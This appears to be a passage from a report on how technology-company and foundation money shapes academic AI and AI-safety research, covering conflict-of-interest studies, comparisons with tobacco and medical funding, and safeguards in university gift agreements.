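The best-known early study, a 2021 conference paper by Abdalla and Abdalla, compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. It looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, 49 of whom had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. Of those 49, 33 gave enough information to classify their funding, and 19 of the 33 (58 percent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point in their careers. When the study also counted student funding and past jobs, the number rose to 32.

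The 58 percent leaves out 16 professors whose funding is unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 39 percent, if none of them had company funding, to 71 percent, if all of them did. The companies also don't seem to have singled out ethicists. Among all the AI professors with known funding in the same study, 48 out of 83, also 58 percent, had company money. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies meant to influence academia, and they don't question the integrity of individual researchers. The study's data end in April 2020, before Anthropic existed.

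A later and larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10 percent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public and nonprofit funders supported 51 percent. About 12 percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. This may be because companies pick better researchers or give them more computing power, and citation counts don't show whether a paper's conclusions favor the funder.

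*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that one in three papers on natural language processing has a conflict of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg take no position on whether this does any harm.

A study of social media research bears more directly on influence. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. About half had an author who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken money from one of them, or collaborated with its employees.

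These ties were more common than average in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work, which is more likely to reveal harm that the companies cause. If company money steered research toward users and away from products, it would produce this pattern, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause. The companies may have changed what researchers studied, or chosen researchers who were already studying misinformation.

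A company can distort a field just by choosing which researchers to fund. The tobacco industry's research council said in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of its money went to research that had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the people in charge of the funding, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Many of the scientists presumably did honest work and reported it accurately. The evidence of the industry's motives came from internal documents released through litigation, and no comparable evidence exists for AI companies' research grants.

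Medicine has better data on how funding relates to results. *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis*, a review of research on spinal implants, cites a review of 100 randomized trials from leading orthopedic journals. About 85 percent of the industry-funded trials favored the treatment, significantly more than the other trials. This correlation doesn't show that the money changed the results, because companies may pay mainly for trials of treatments they have good reason to think will work. Showing that would take something closer to an experiment, such as comparing applicants who narrowly won company grants with those who narrowly missed them, and none of the AI studies does this.

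The newest corporate money raises the same question about selection. In June 2026 Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to a fund for research on AI and the economy. The fund will pay for trials and evaluations of public policies that the company "deems promising", according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. Researchers could evaluate those policies honestly while policies that Anthropic finds less promising, perhaps because they would cost it more, go untested. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science who worked on the social media study, criticizes the offer in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), where she calls the social sciences "funding-starved" but asks "at what cost" they would take the money.

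None of this applies easily to charitable foundations, which have funded most of the AI safety centers in this report. A foundation has no product to defend, but it may have strong views about which risks matter, and it can choose people who share them. An endowment from a company doesn't remove the company's influence either, if the company picks the subject at the start. Google's gift for the Hinton Chair at Toronto leaves the topic fairly open, so the university's choice of professor will matter more than Google's stated purpose.

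### The case for grants

Grant renewals regularly let outsiders judge the quality of a center's work. Some of the early engineering centers lost their NSF funding at renewal, while CHAI received a larger grant. An endowed center faces such a review only if its university requires one, and a university may have little reason to upset a group that costs it nothing.

A center with several funders can also afford to offend one of them. Suppose it has a budget of £2 million. A funder that supplies 80 percent can threaten to take away £1.6 million, whereas one of five equal funders can threaten only £400,000. Spreading the money also prevents a sudden collapse. If each of the five has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that all five leave at once is 1 in 100,000. With a single funder, the center has a 1 in 10 chance of losing everything. (The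 average loss is the same in both cases.)

AI safety centers have rarely had such a balance. Four of the six grant-funded centers compared earlier (FHI, GPI, CHAI and CSET) received large grants from Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of CSET's income. A director who relies on such grants would need courage to publish criticism of the funder's view of AI, even if the funder would welcome it. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy altered a center's findings, though it did attach conditions to FHI's largest grant.

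More donors may be on the way. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. In September 2026, that projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic went public in November. Only some of this money would go to AI safety, and even less to universities.

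These donors could free centers from reliance on one foundation, but the donors would not be fully independent of one another. People who became rich at the same company may know the same advisers and share the company's view of the risks, and their wealth rises and falls with the same share price. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. But the donors could disagree sharply, and some may support critics of their own employers.

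An endowment has one clear advantage over yearly grants. If a donor gives a university shares in AI companies, and the university sells them and spreads the money across other investments, the center's income no longer depends on the success of the companies it studies, whereas a yearly grant from the same donor would still depend on it.

### Safeguards in gift agreements

The simplest safeguard is to give donors no part in appointments. A clause leaving the final decision to the university is weaker. Nearly all the George Mason agreements had such a clause, and Cabrera still found them unacceptable. A donor can reasonably specify the field of a professorship and then leave the choice of professor to academics.

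Advisory boards can limit donors' influence or increase it. TUM promised an independent board as protection against Facebook, while the board proposed at Yale would have given donors influence. The effect depends on who appoints the members and whether the board can do more than advise. Yale's experience is also a reason to delete unused powers, since someone may invoke them in a later dispute.

A university can ask for the whole gift at the start, or for a contract that obliges the donor to pay each installment unless the university breaks specific terms. Either arrangement would prevent a donor from stopping payments without giving a reason, as Facebook reportedly had the right to do. If a donor refuses to give up that right, a center could keep a year's spending in reserve, as FHI did in 2017.

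Many universities also have committees that review gifts, often by examining the donor's reputation. But the trouble at Yale began long after the university had accepted the money. Yale therefore asked its new committee how faculty could more easily raise concerns about both existing and prospective gifts, according to Insight Into Academia's *Yale Committee to Investigate Donor Influences on Academic Freedom*.

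Publishing the agreement lets outsiders check a university's promises. The Bavarian ministry could not check TUM's, and nobody outside Oxford can tell what rights Schwarzman kept. At George Mason, the release of a few old agreements led to a review of hundreds and to new rules within about a year. This is good evidence that publication can expose bad terms and embarrass a university into changing them, but it doesn't show that the new rules have prevented donor influence since.

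Researchers can also disclose their own funding, but many don't. In the social media study, fewer than half of the papers with ties to industry disclosed them, and 42 percent of those declaring no competing interests had ties that the journals' rules appeared to cover. In AI policy, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of a prominent policy article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including some that future AI rules might affect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier paper led by Bak-Coleman, proposes that journals audit past papers and that journalists routinely ask scientists about industry funding.

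Full disclosure tells readers that a conflict of interest exists but does not remove it. Abdalla and Abdalla favor eliminating or severely limiting financial relationships between researchers and companies. That would protect researchers from company pressure, but they could lose access to data and systems that only the companies have, and AI safety centers would depend more on the few foundations that already support them.

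No published study seems to have compared universities with and without these safeguards. A fairly inexpensive study could use George Mason's records to check whether professors hired under the old agreements differed in their views or later work from colleagues hired in the same years without a donor on the committee.
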